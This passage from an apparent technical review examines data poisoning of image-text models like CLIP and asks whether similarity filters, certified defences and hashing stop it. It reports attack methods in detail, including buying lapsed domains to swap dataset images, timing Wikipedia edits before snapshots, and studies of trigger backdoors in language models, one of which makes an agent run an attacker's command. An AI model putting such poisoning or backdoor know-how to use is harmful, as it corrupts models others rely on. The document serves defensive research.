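| 1 standard deviation higher | 0.38 | 31.7% | 205 |

When the two distributions are equal, the filter does no better than discarding pairs at random, whatever the cutoff. In the last row, it does worse than random. Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ but not in which direction, while the filter removes only low scores. An attacker therefore doesn't need to match clean scores closely, as long as the planted pairs score at least as high.

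The limit applies only to detectors that use the score alone. Two pairs with the same score can differ in every other way, and a method that examines the whole pair or compares it with others may still tell them apart. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* similarly argues that several text samples from one source are much easier to classify together than one alone, because the total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples accumulate. A curator who knew which pairs came from the same source could exploit this, whereas a score threshold is applied to each pair separately.

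### What remains after filtering

The poison fraction after filtering follows from simple counting. Let a be the share of poisoned pairs that the filter keeps and c the share of clean pairs. Of the original pool, εa is poisoned and kept, and (1 − ε)c is clean and kept. The new poison fraction is

εa / (εa + (1 − ε)c)

Take 300 poisoned pairs in a pool of 3 million, so that ε is 0.01%, and a filter that keeps 30% of the clean pairs. About 900,000 clean pairs remain, and the outcome depends on a:

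| Share of poisoned pairs kept (a) | Poisoned pairs left | Poison fraction after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 300 | 0.033% |
| 0.30 | 90 | 0.010% |
| 0.03 | 9 | 0.001% |

When the poison fraction ε is small, filtering multiplies it by about a/c, where a is the fraction of planted pairs that pass the filter and c is the fraction of clean pairs that pass. If all the planted pairs pass, a stricter filter therefore raises the poison fraction more. A filter that keeps only 10% of the clean pairs, as LAION-5B's cutoffs roughly did, can raise it tenfold.

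In the last row, the filter has a recall of 97% and cuts the poison fraction to a tenth of its original value. It still leaves nine poisoned pairs, and some targeted attacks have worked with three in a pool of this size. To leave fewer than three on average, the filter needs a recall above 99%. With the normal distributions of the previous table, poisoned pairs would have to score at least 1.8 standard deviations below clean ones on average.

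Detection papers often summarise how well a score ranks the data with a single number, the AUROC. For a similarity filter, this is the probability that a random clean pair scores higher than a random poisoned one. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, worked out what the AUROC guarantees about the data a filter keeps. They studied mislabelled images, but their proof depends only on how examples are ranked, so it also applies to similarity scores. If a filter keeps the top 30% of pairs, an AUROC of at least 0.79 is needed to guarantee that the kept set is no more contaminated than a random selection. At that threshold, poisoned pairs outscore clean ones in at most 21% of comparisons.

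Even a filter with a much better AUROC may leave too many planted pairs. Each planted pair that passes the cutoff scores higher than the 70% of clean pairs that fail. If planted pairs score higher in a share A of all comparisons with clean pairs, then at most about A/0.70 of them can pass. This is the small-ε case of Horváth and colleagues' bound. With an AUROC of 0.95, A is 0.05 and up to 21 of the 300 planted pairs could remain.

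### When a cutoff works

A threshold can stop an attack that depends on captions contradicting their images, such as the one that paired images of aeroplanes with captions about sheep. Such pairs should score far below most clean ones if the attacker doesn't try to hide the contradiction. But not every attack depends on contradictory captions. Li and colleagues argue that similarity measures how plausible a pair is, whereas an attack succeeds through the combined effect of its pairs on training. Poisoned pairs can have ordinary scores and still all push the model towards the same wrong answer.

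The scoring model must also detect the contradiction, so it has to be clean and independent of the pool. Pareek and colleagues could train theirs on the raw pool only because random mismatches do not train the model to make any particular association.

Finally, the poisoned scores have to be far enough below the clean ones that too few poisoned examples survive to do harm. In the linear model, the gap between the two averages is r, while the standard deviation of clean scores grows only like √r, so the separation improves as the number of concepts increases. The gap is 2.8 standard deviations with r = 16, but only 1.4 with r = 4. Noise narrows this separation, and an attacker who can compute the scores in advance can close it.

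### Certified bounds

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. A certified defence has a proven upper limit on the damage that any attack within a given budget can do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated such limits for a defender who deletes all points outside a permitted region, then trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and the whole procedure, and can add εn points to the n clean ones.

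For any candidate classifier, they add up two terms:

average loss on the clean data + ε × the largest loss of any permitted point

The second term covers every possible attack, because no attack can raise a given classifier's loss more than repeating the single worst permitted point does. An algorithm then searches for the classifier with the smallest total. That total is the certificate, an upper limit on the loss of the defender's final classifier. The certificate assumes that loss on the training data is close to loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove too many important clean points.

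"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" first considers an idealised filter that knows the true average of each class and removes points too far from it. With planted points amounting to 30% of the clean data, the paper certifies an error of at most 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10% for telling dogs from fish. Its strongest attacks produced an error of only 4%. For film reviews, however, planting just 3% raised the error in judging whether a review was positive from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, which gives an attacker a great deal of room within the region the filter permits.

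The filter became much weaker when it had to estimate the class averages from the poisoned data. Planting 30% then raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on dogs and fish. The planted points shifted the averages, which moved the permitted region and let through points that the idealised filter would have rejected. With 5% or less planted, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets. A scoring model trained elsewhere is like their idealised filter because the attacker cannot shift it, while one trained on the pool is like the filter that relies on poisoned averages. Their result supports using an independent scoring model, although the harm they measured came from far more planted data than one pair in ten thousand.

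The certificates do not transfer to CLIP. They require a convex loss (one without misleading local minima), and a neural network's loss is not convex. Calculating them also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend them for assessing a defence at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system. Finally, they bound only the average error, which hardly changes if the model misclassifies one photograph.

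In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the same three researchers (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) attacked five filters that are fitted to the poisoned data, including ones based on nearest neighbours and on training loss. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past these filters. Their own attacks, designed to evade them, raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% with 3% planted data. They explain that anomaly detectors suit anomalies that arise independently, as in a noisy natural process, while an attacker can coordinate the planted points. For example, a few points placed close together look normal to a filter that rejects anything far from its neighbours. Random and coordinated mismatches differ in the same way in the linear model.

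Certificates also exist for other learning methods. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) develops one for models trained by gradient descent, and describes earlier ones that use randomised smoothing or differential privacy in more limited settings. Another approach splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so that one planted example can corrupt only one vote. Each model then has much less data to learn from. If 300 of 3 million pairs are planted, they could corrupt 300 votes and reduce the winner's lead by 600, so the vote needs at least 601 models, each trained on about 5,000 pairs, compared with the 400 million used to train CLIP.

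### Backdoors that are ordinary features

Certificates and filters both need an assumption about what distinguishes planted data from clean data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can avoid making one, because a trigger can be indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the result tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. Yet a clean dataset could also contain many cats in hats, all correctly labelled. For the same reason, a similarity filter would have no grounds for removing a picture of a cat in a hat captioned "a cat in a hat".

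Some triggers occur without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers had a similar effect for deer. If a planted hat counts as a backdoor and a naturally occurring tennis ball does not, the distinction depends on who put it there, which the training data do not record.

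Existing defences therefore rely on further assumptions, and each assumption suggests a way to evade the defence. Some defences rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group in a model's internal representation, which an adaptive attack can prevent. Others rely on the trigger being small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Others rely on poisoned examples not helping the model on clean data, but correctly labelled poisons can help. A similarity filter relies on poisoned captions fitting their images badly.

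Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which an additional training example changes the model's output most. They argue that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger. To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small classifiers on random subsets of a poisoned dataset, then removed the training images that ranked as most suspicious. In eight tests, accuracy on images with the trigger was then 83% to 85%, compared with as little as 11% without a defence. However, the planted images made up at least 1.5% of the data, 150 times the share considered here, and training 100,000 versions of CLIP would be infeasible.

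Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) formalize the argument as a theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They consider a detector that must decide whether a training set contains a backdoor, knowing the distribution of clean data perfectly but nothing about the attack. If the data can take infinitely many values, then for every such detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than chance. With finitely many values, detection becomes possible given enough data, but for images of 32 × 32 pixels their bound requires more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples. The theorem rules out a detector that works against every attack, but it concerns the worst case over all distributions, and they stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

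The detector in their illustration resembles a similarity filter. It reduces each labelled example to one number, its position along a fixed direction, and checks whether these numbers have the distribution expected of clean data. An attacker who knows the direction flips the labels of some examples and moves the points so that the distribution stays the same. In the simulation, the attacker replaced half of 150 examples this way. This changed the classifier's decision boundary, but the detector's statistical test detected nothing unusual.

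Replacing filtering with a more robust training method does not necessarily avoid the difficulty. Manoj and Blum proved that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is nearly equivalent to identifying and deleting the planted examples, so an efficient solution to one problem would yield a solution to the other.

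## Attacks without a filter: how few poisoned pairs are enough

A filter that lets nine poisoned pairs through protects a model only if nine pairs are too few to harm it. Carlini and Terzis measured how many an attacker needs by adding poisoned pairs to the training data of CLIP models. They used Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned web images, and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a larger collection. They ran no similarity filter on the poisoned data, so their results show the harm done by pairs that reach training.

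### Three pairs for one photograph

For each targeted attack, Carlini and Terzis picked a random photograph and a random wrong label from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They planted between 1 and 512 pairs that joined the photograph to captions mentioning the wrong label. With three planted pairs among 3 million, about 40% of the models gave the photograph the intended label, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. That is about 13 of the 32 models, and a repeat of the experiment could easily have produced 10 or 16.

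Three planted pairs can be enough partly because training repeats them. The models went through the data 30 times, so each saw planted pairs 90 times in all. A model can fit a planted pair by moving the photograph's embedding towards the caption's, which helps this attacker, or by moving the caption's towards the photograph's, which does not. Carlini and Terzis used varied captions to encourage the first, because moving one image's embedding is easier for the model than moving the embeddings of many different captions.

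The attack worked equally well against a simple classifier trained on the model's image embeddings, which is another common way to use the model. In the larger collection, planting 15 pairs among 15 million succeeded about 20% of the time. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, where only some training images have labels, needed to poison a share of the data about 1,000 times larger.

A backdoor requires more poisoned pairs than a targeted attack because the model has to learn a rule that holds for any image with the trigger. Carlini and Terzis put their checkerboard patch on many different images and gave each a caption about the target label. With 300 such pairs among 3 million, or one in ten thousand, the backdoor worked about 50% of the time. Several targeted attacks can share a model, but each backdoor needed its own, so they trained 32 models for each of three poison fractions,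 which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Unlike the targeted attack, the backdoor sometimes worked when CLIP classified images by comparing them with text labels but failed against a classifier trained on the same embeddings, and they could not explain why.

Both attacks use mismatched poison, the kind that a similarity filter has the best chance of removing. Carlini and Terzis discuss only one cleaning step, removing duplicate images, and they argue that an attacker can always evade it.

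### Number or share

Larger datasets are safer if an attack needs a certain share of the pool, because the attacker has to plant more pairs, but not if it needs only a certain number. Carlini and Terzis tested whether the share or the number matters by shrinking the 3-million-pair dataset while keeping the number of planted pairs constant.

For this test, they used a measure that requires training fewer models than attack success does. In a model with a backdoor, any two images that carry the trigger patch have similar embeddings, whatever else they show. Two random images without the patch had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. After training with 300 poisoned pairs, two images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, about five standard deviations higher. They call this difference, measured in standard deviations, the backdoor z-score. It varies less between training runs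 than the success rate does, so they needed only eight models for each setting.

With 300 planted pairs, the score stayed about the same as the training set grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, although the poison fraction fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 planted pairs, the score stayed steady up to a million pairs, then weakened at two and three million. The number of planted pairs therefore mattered more than the fraction, but only while it was comfortably above some minimum, which seems to rise slowly with the size of the training set. The largest training set tested, at 3 million pairs, was less than a hundredth the size of CLIP's original one.

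Larger models were easier to attack. Models with a million parameters never learned the backdoor, those with 5 million learned it in some runs, and those with 30 million learned it every time. Developers usually train larger models on larger datasets, which dilute the poisoned pairs, but the extra capacity may offset some of that dilution.

### The comparison with language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the same question on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but 0.00016% for the largest,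 which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Model size and dataset size grew together in the main comparison, so greater capacity could have hidden the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. When they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But further training on clean data alone gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

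Souly and colleagues left open whether behaviour more complex than gibberish, which is easy to learn, needs more poisoned documents, and whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make a model that operates a computer run an attacker's command when it met a trigger, even after clean training in following instructions and using tools. They counted an attack as successful if the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the attack on a model with 4 billion parameters succeeded for 20% of prompts. With 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it succeeded for 1.4%.

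So this behaviour almost never appeared, even with ten times as many poisoned documents as had reliably produced gibberish. The low figures are uncertain, because Hu and colleagues trained only one model at each reduced fraction, and 0.01% gave a lower rate (0.8%) than 0.0005% did. They also kept the dataset the same size, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together. Their experiment therefore does not contradict the idea that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough, but it shows that 250 is not a general threshold. The choice of trigger also mattered a great deal. At 0.1%, a trigger based on ordinary file paths worked on 93% of prompts, while the rare string of characters used in the tests at lower fractions worked on about 10% on average.

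Some effects may depend more on the poisoned share of the data than on the number of poisoned examples. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival, without any trigger. They increased both the model and its training data about twentyfold while keeping the poisoned fraction constant, so the number of planted examples rose by the same factor. The bias before instruction training stayed roughly stable. If only the number mattered, the bias should have grown, unless it had already reached its limit. After instruction training, the larger models also kept less of the bias, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of their backdoor. One possible reason is that ordinary text also discusses the two companies and can counteract the planted claims, but it contains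 no examples of how to respond to a secret trigger.

Diluting the poisoned data with clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The other digits had correct labels and no patch. The classifier read 9.8% of patched pictures of those other digits as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, this rose to 60.5%.

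Without the extra pictures, every 0 to 4 in the training data had both a patch and the label 7, so the classifier could learn to predict the label from the digit's shape. The clean pictures ruled out shape and left the patch as the feature that predicted the 7. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, where 5,000 planted examples had no effect alone but a strong effect after the researchers added 100,000 similar clean examples. The attack still needed a minimum number of planted examples, however much clean data they added. A web-scale pool already contains plenty of images without the trigger, so an attacker would not have to add clean ones. Because planted examples can have no effect alone, a curator who trains a test model only on suspicious pairs could wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

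The share remains the natural measure of general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative loss of quality followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poison fraction and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. With a loss of this form, diluting the same bad text in more clean text always reduces the damage. Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors, and they used larger fractions than studies of targeted attacks do, because they were interested in overall quality.

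None of the language-model studies used image-caption pairs, so they can't supply a threshold for CLIP. They do support the pattern in Carlini and Terzis' scaling test, in which a trigger can take hold once the model has seen enough poisoned examples, almost regardless of how much clean data surrounds them. For a curator who fears a backdoor, the number of poisoned pairs that survive filtering is therefore more useful to know than the poison fraction afterwards. Even one in ten thousand is many pairs in a large pool. In LAION-400M, it is over 100 times the 300 pairs that gave Carlini and Terzis a 50% success rate.

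### A test on 400 million pairs

Carlini and Terzis could choose both the image and the caption of each planted pair. An attacker who buys expired domains can replace the images hosted there but has to accept the captions already in the published list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this more limited control is enough for an attack, using a private copy of LAION-400M so that nobody else received the poisoned data.

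Researchers chose ten ImageNet classes as the wrong labels they wanted a CLIP model to give. For each class, they found 1,000 captions that contained its name and whose images were on domains for sale, and replaced all 1,000 images with a single unrelated photograph. Buying the domains for all ten classes would have cost at most $1,000. The model trained on this data gave six of the ten photographs the intended wrong label.

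The second goal was to fool the content filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP embeddings to recognise sexual and other unsuitable images. Carlini and colleagues chose ten harmless pictures and paired each with 1,000 captions that LAION's records marked as unsafe. The filter then flagged nine of the ten.

The 1,000 images for each target are 0.00025% of the dataset, as the paper's main text states; an appendix gives 0.000025%, which is ten times too small. All twenty attacks shared one model to save computation, so the dataset contained about 20,000 replaced images, or 0.005%. That is half the number an attacker who controls one pair in ten thousand could replace. The success rates are rough because they come from a single trained model and only ten targets for each goal. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

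These results complicate the case for a constant number, at least for attacks on a single photograph:

| Dataset | Planted pairs per target | Share of dataset | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| YFCC, 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| LAION-400M, 400 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |

If three poisoned pairs gave a 40% chance in a dataset of any size, 15 should have done better than three, and 1,000 should have succeeded almost every time. The success rates follow the poisoned share of the dataset more closely than the number of poisoned pairs. But the comparison is loose, because the datasets and models differ and the attacker could not write the captions in the last row. Clean data may also counteract an attack on a targeted photograph more than it counteracts a backdoor. A larger dataset contains more ordinary photographs that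 resemble the target, and their accurate captions pull its embedding back towards the correct position. Clean images don't carry the trigger, so they don't counteract a backdoor in this way.

LAION's filter had scored only the original images. Carlini and colleagues trained on the replacements without running the filter again, so their success does not show that the altered pairs could have passed it. A photograph of something else with a caption about apples might well have failed.

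An attacker has years to make such replacements. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests they received, without serving any images. By a conservative count, users downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month and Conceptual Captions at least 29 times a month. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of the images in COYO-700M, another large image-text dataset, for less than $1,000 even on the day it came out, because some domains had lapsed while its makers were still collecting the data.

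### The cost of checking every image

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each image, as DataComp does. The user's download program then discards any image that does not match, however well it would score.

This check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million were unchanged, so requiring matching hashes would have left only a third of the dataset. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more, but an attacker can construct a different image with nearly the same hash.

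Maintainers only partly acted on the warning. They added hashes to six datasets, including LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B and Conceptual Captions. Carlini and colleagues also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. Checking remained optional for LAION-400M, which they attribute to many users preferring an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets released after they first published their warning had no hashes. Hashes also don't help if nobody checks them. Two older collections of face photographs already had hashes, but nearly all the download programs written for them did not check them.

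Nobody had saved the original image files for LAION-400M, so hashes computed later can only show that an image has not changed since the download they were computed from. Even a hash made at collection can't show that the image was harmless, only that it is the one the maintainer collected, so an attacker who posts a poisoned pair before the crawl gets a valid hash for it.

### Posting and waiting for the crawler

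Graf and colleagues estimated how much of the text an attacker posts in website comment sections would reach a training set. They took copies of pages from a public web archive, replaced real comments with their own text, and ran the edited pages through the cleaning steps of a recent language-model dataset.

Graf and colleagues' program could recognise a comment section on about 3.4% of pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

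The filters removed 94.5% of the inserted comments but also 92.8% of the real ones. They made the attack more laborious, but they hardly distinguished planted text from ordinary text. The 0.13% figure does not carry over to CLIP, because these filters work on text and an attacker poisoning CLIP needs to place an image with its caption. Graf and colleagues also found that text placed through automated advertisements would not get into the data at all, because web archives do not capture it as part of the page.

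Even a site that removes bad content promptly may not do so before the content is copied. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of its articles, and Carlini and colleagues found they could predict when each article would be copied, usually to within half an hour. An attacker could edit an article shortly before then, and the copy would preserve the edit even if a volunteer reversed it minutes later. The researchers estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, though rate limits and bans would probably keep an attacker well below that.

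### Poisoning outside the laboratory

When Carlini and colleagues published their work on lapsed domains, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They had searched for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, they found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed within months of the dataset's release. The researchers inspected only a few thousand of the domains, so a small attack could easily have gone unnoticed among so many ordinary changes.

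By 2026, some people were openly trying to poison AI models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to add hidden links to faulty code, hoping that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Its organisers want to damage language models in general, which would require a substantial share of the training data, and Landymore reports no effect on any model. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, August 2026) describes an online forum with 46,000 followers that discusses data poisoning. According to the article, groups of this kind once got an AI search summary to repeat an invented story about Donald Trump's death. Such summaries can draw on web pages found during the search, so the incident does not show that anyone poisoned a model's training data.

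Both campaigns involve text, and their organizers are open about their aims. A targeted attack on an image-text model would be much harder to notice because ordinary testing does not reveal it.

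## Filters without an attacker: large-scale curation studies

Carlini and Terzis planted pairs in the training data but did not filter it. Builders of large datasets have filtered billions of pairs with no known planted examples, and they judge a filter by the accuracy of a model trained on the remaining pairs. Their experiments measure how well a similarity score removes ordinary noise, and some also show which pairs it misjudges.

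### From a fixed cutoff to a controlled comparison

Besides applying LAION-400M's similarity cutoff of 0.3, Schuhmann and colleagues dropped captions shorter than five characters, image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, and duplicates. The finished dataset alone does not show how much each rule contributes to the accuracy of a model trained on it.

Gadre and colleagues designed DataComp to make such comparisons possible. They extracted about 88 billion candidate pairs from web archives, tried to download 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion. After removing unsafe material and near-copies of test images, they drew 12.8 billion pairs at random as the pool. Every entrant trains the same model with the same settings on the same total number of pairs, counting repeats, however many the filter keeps. If that total is 12.8 billion and the filter keeps a quarter of the pool, the model trains on each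 pair four times. The model is then tested on 38 classification and retrieval tasks without further training. The best known is ImageNet, where the model has to choose the right label for each photograph from 1,000 options.

Three smaller versions of the pool let researchers with less computing power take part. The table gives the percentage accuracy on ImageNet at each scale. Models trained on larger pools also get more training and, from 1.28 billion pairs up, are larger.

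| Pool size and pairs seen | No filter | LAION-2B's rule | Top 30% by score | Top 30% and ImageNet-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 2.5 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 128 million | 17.6 | 23.0 | 27.3 | 29.7 |
| 1.28 billion | 45.9 | 55.3 | 57.8 | 63.1 |
| 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 79.2 |

LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, required an English caption and a similarity score above 0.28, which keeps about a tenth of the pool. Keeping the top 30% by score worked better at every scale. The filter in the last column also requires the image to resemble ImageNet's training photographs, so part of its lead on ImageNet comes from tailoring the data to the test.

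A filtered set is smaller, so the model sees each pair more often, and that alone might have changed the results. Gadre and colleagues checked this by training on random subsets of the pool. Larger random subsets were always better, so the gain from filtering must come from which pairs the filter keeps. With score filtering, accuracy peaked when they kept about 30% of the pairs, because a stricter cutoff left too little variety and a looser one let in too much noise.

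### Better data for the scoring model

All of these filters used a model from OpenAI. Fang and colleagues trained their own models to study what makes a good scoring model. On the pool of 128 million pairs, where the unfiltered result is 17.6%, they reached 28.9% with a CLIP model trained on CC12M. CC12M is a public collection of 12 million captioned images that is much cleaner than raw web data. OpenAI's model of the same size gave 28.5%, although it had learned from 400 million pairs. Other kinds of filter trained on CC12M did worse. A classifier that separates CC12M's images from ordinary web images reached 21.8% at best, and a model that scores pairs by how well it can reconstruct them reached 23.7%.

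For their final dataset, Fang and colleagues trained the scoring model on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, fine-tuned it on three collections that included ImageNet's training photographs, and kept the top 15% of the pool. Models trained on the filtered data reached 37.1% accuracy on ImageNet at the 128-million scale and 81.4% at the largest. In a test at the 1.28-billion scale, the fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8% but the average over all 38 tasks only from 55.0% to 56.0%.

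A model trained on both the 357 million verified pairs and web pairs selected by OpenAI's model reached 70.6% on ImageNet. When the verified pairs were used only to train the scoring model, before any fine-tuning, the result was 72.9%. Good pairs helped more in the scoring model's training set than in the final model's because they influenced the choice of every other pair. Bad pairs in the scoring model's training set might have a similarly large effect.

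### Ordinary web data in the scoring model's training set

Fang and colleagues trained scoring models on sets of 10 million pairs. They started with good pairs from CC12M and replaced them step by step with unfiltered web pairs until none of the good pairs remained. They then used each scoring model to filter the same separate pool of 128 million web pairs, and trained a new CLIP model on each filtered set.

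Adding web data to the good pool lowered the scoring models' own ImageNet accuracy only slowly, but even a small portion left their selections only slightly better than unfiltered data. Fang and colleagues describe the pool as "poisoned" at this point, but they use the word figuratively, since the bad pairs came from ordinary web data and not from an attacker.

They do not explain why the two measures diverge. One possible reason is that classification only requires the right label to score higher than the other labels for the same photo, whereas a filter compares scores across different photos. A model that has learned to treat boilerplate captions as matches could still score "dog" above "cat" for a photo of a dog while scoring junk pairs as high as good ones.

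A curator therefore cannot rely on ImageNet accuracy to detect a contaminated scoring model. Fang and colleagues had already found that a model with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's could filter just as well, so high ImageNet accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for good filtering.

The experiment does not show that an attacker with one pair in ten thousand could ruin the filter in the same way. The web data made up a far larger share than that, and it made the filter worse at separating good pairs from bad across the whole pool. An attacker wants only to raise the scores of a few false pairings while everything else works as before. The experiment does not measure how many coordinated pairs that takes, but the number could be much smaller than the amount of random noise needed to spoil a filter, because random mismatches partly cancel each other out, unlike coordinated ones.

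A later result is more encouraging, even for random noise. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) started with the 11.5 million pairs still available from DataComp's smallest pool. A CLIP model trained on all of them averaged 13.5% over the 38 tasks. They used that model to select the top 30% of the pairs, trained a second model from scratch on the selection, used the second model to filter the full pool again, and so on.

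| Scoring model that selected the training data | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| Model trained on the raw pool | 14.6% |
| Second model in the chain | 15.4% |
| Third model in the chain | 15.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 15.8% |

A scoring model trained only on raw web data already gave about half the benefit of OpenAI's, and after three rounds the remaining difference was within the variation between training runs. So the method seems able to recover from ordinary noise, at least at this small scale. Recovering from planted pairs may be harder, because a false association that the first model learns could survive every later round. Nicolicioiu and colleagues planted no such pairs, so they did not test this.

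### Wrong captions with high scores

Even a scoring model that nobody has tampered with makes errors in both directions. Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues, in *Sieve*, give four examples from web data:

| Caption | What the image shows | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Road closed and area evacuated during work in Washington Township, Pennsylvania | A construction site with water coming out of it | 0.31 |
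| The best places to stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand | A living room with a couch | 0.30 |
| The Great Sphinx of Giza | The Sphinx and the pyramids | 0.25 |
| A view of the interior pool | An indoor swimming pool | 0.23 |

LAION-2B's cutoff of 0.28 would keep the first two pairs and discard the last two. Mahmoud and colleagues blame the noisy captions in CLIP's own training data. Travel sites put pictures of hotel rooms under headlines about destinations, so a model trained on the web may well learn to associate the two. The Kaikoura caption describes the page rather than the picture, though it isn't false.

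False captions can pass too. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) gave CLIP the official portrait of Barack Obama with a description taken from a conspiracy theory, and the pair scored above 0.3. Several reasonably accurate descriptions of standard test images scored below 0.3. Another known weakness is that CLIP tends to score a pair highly when text in the image overlaps with the caption, even if the image contains little else to learn from.

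These hand-picked cases show that a pair can pass the filter without anyone having optimised it, so an attacker who tried many ordinary pictures with the same misleading caption could expect some to get through. They do not show how often CLIP errs.

Mahmoud and colleagues reduce such errors by having a captioning model write several descriptions of each image. A second model, trained only on text, compares these with the original caption, and the highest similarity becomes the pair's score. On this scale, the Sphinx pair's score rises to 0.91 and the Kaikoura living room's falls to 0.12. Filtering on the mean of the new score and CLIP's raised average benchmark accuracy by 2.6 points on the pool of 128 million pairs and by 1.7 on the pool of 1.28 billion.

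### Selection methods since 2025

The best published methods now perform much better than a plain score threshold. In *Filter Like You Test*, Shechter and Carmon (2025) use the benchmark tasks to train the filter. In each training step, a scoring model assigns weights to a batch of image-text pairs from the web, and a reference CLIP model learns from the weighted batch. The reference model's errors on examples from a target task, such as ImageNet's training photographs, then determine how to adjust the weights. Their best version uses this procedure to combine 12 existing scores into one. It also replaces the cutoff with random sampling, in which pairs with high scores may appear many times.

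| Selection method (128 million pairs) | ImageNet | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| LAION-2B's rule | 23.0% | 29.2% |
| Top 30% by OpenAI's score | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Fang and colleagues, CC12M model | 28.9% | 33.5% |
| Fang and colleagues, best model | 37.1% | 37.3% |
| Shechter and Carmon | 40.1% | 37.5% |

The last step adds 3.0 points on ImageNet but only 0.2 on average. Shechter and Carmon could download only 119 million of the pairs, which lowered their accuracy slightly. A filter trained this way gives more weight to pairs that help on the target tasks, so it would not down-weight a planted pair that does harm elsewhere without affecting those tasks.

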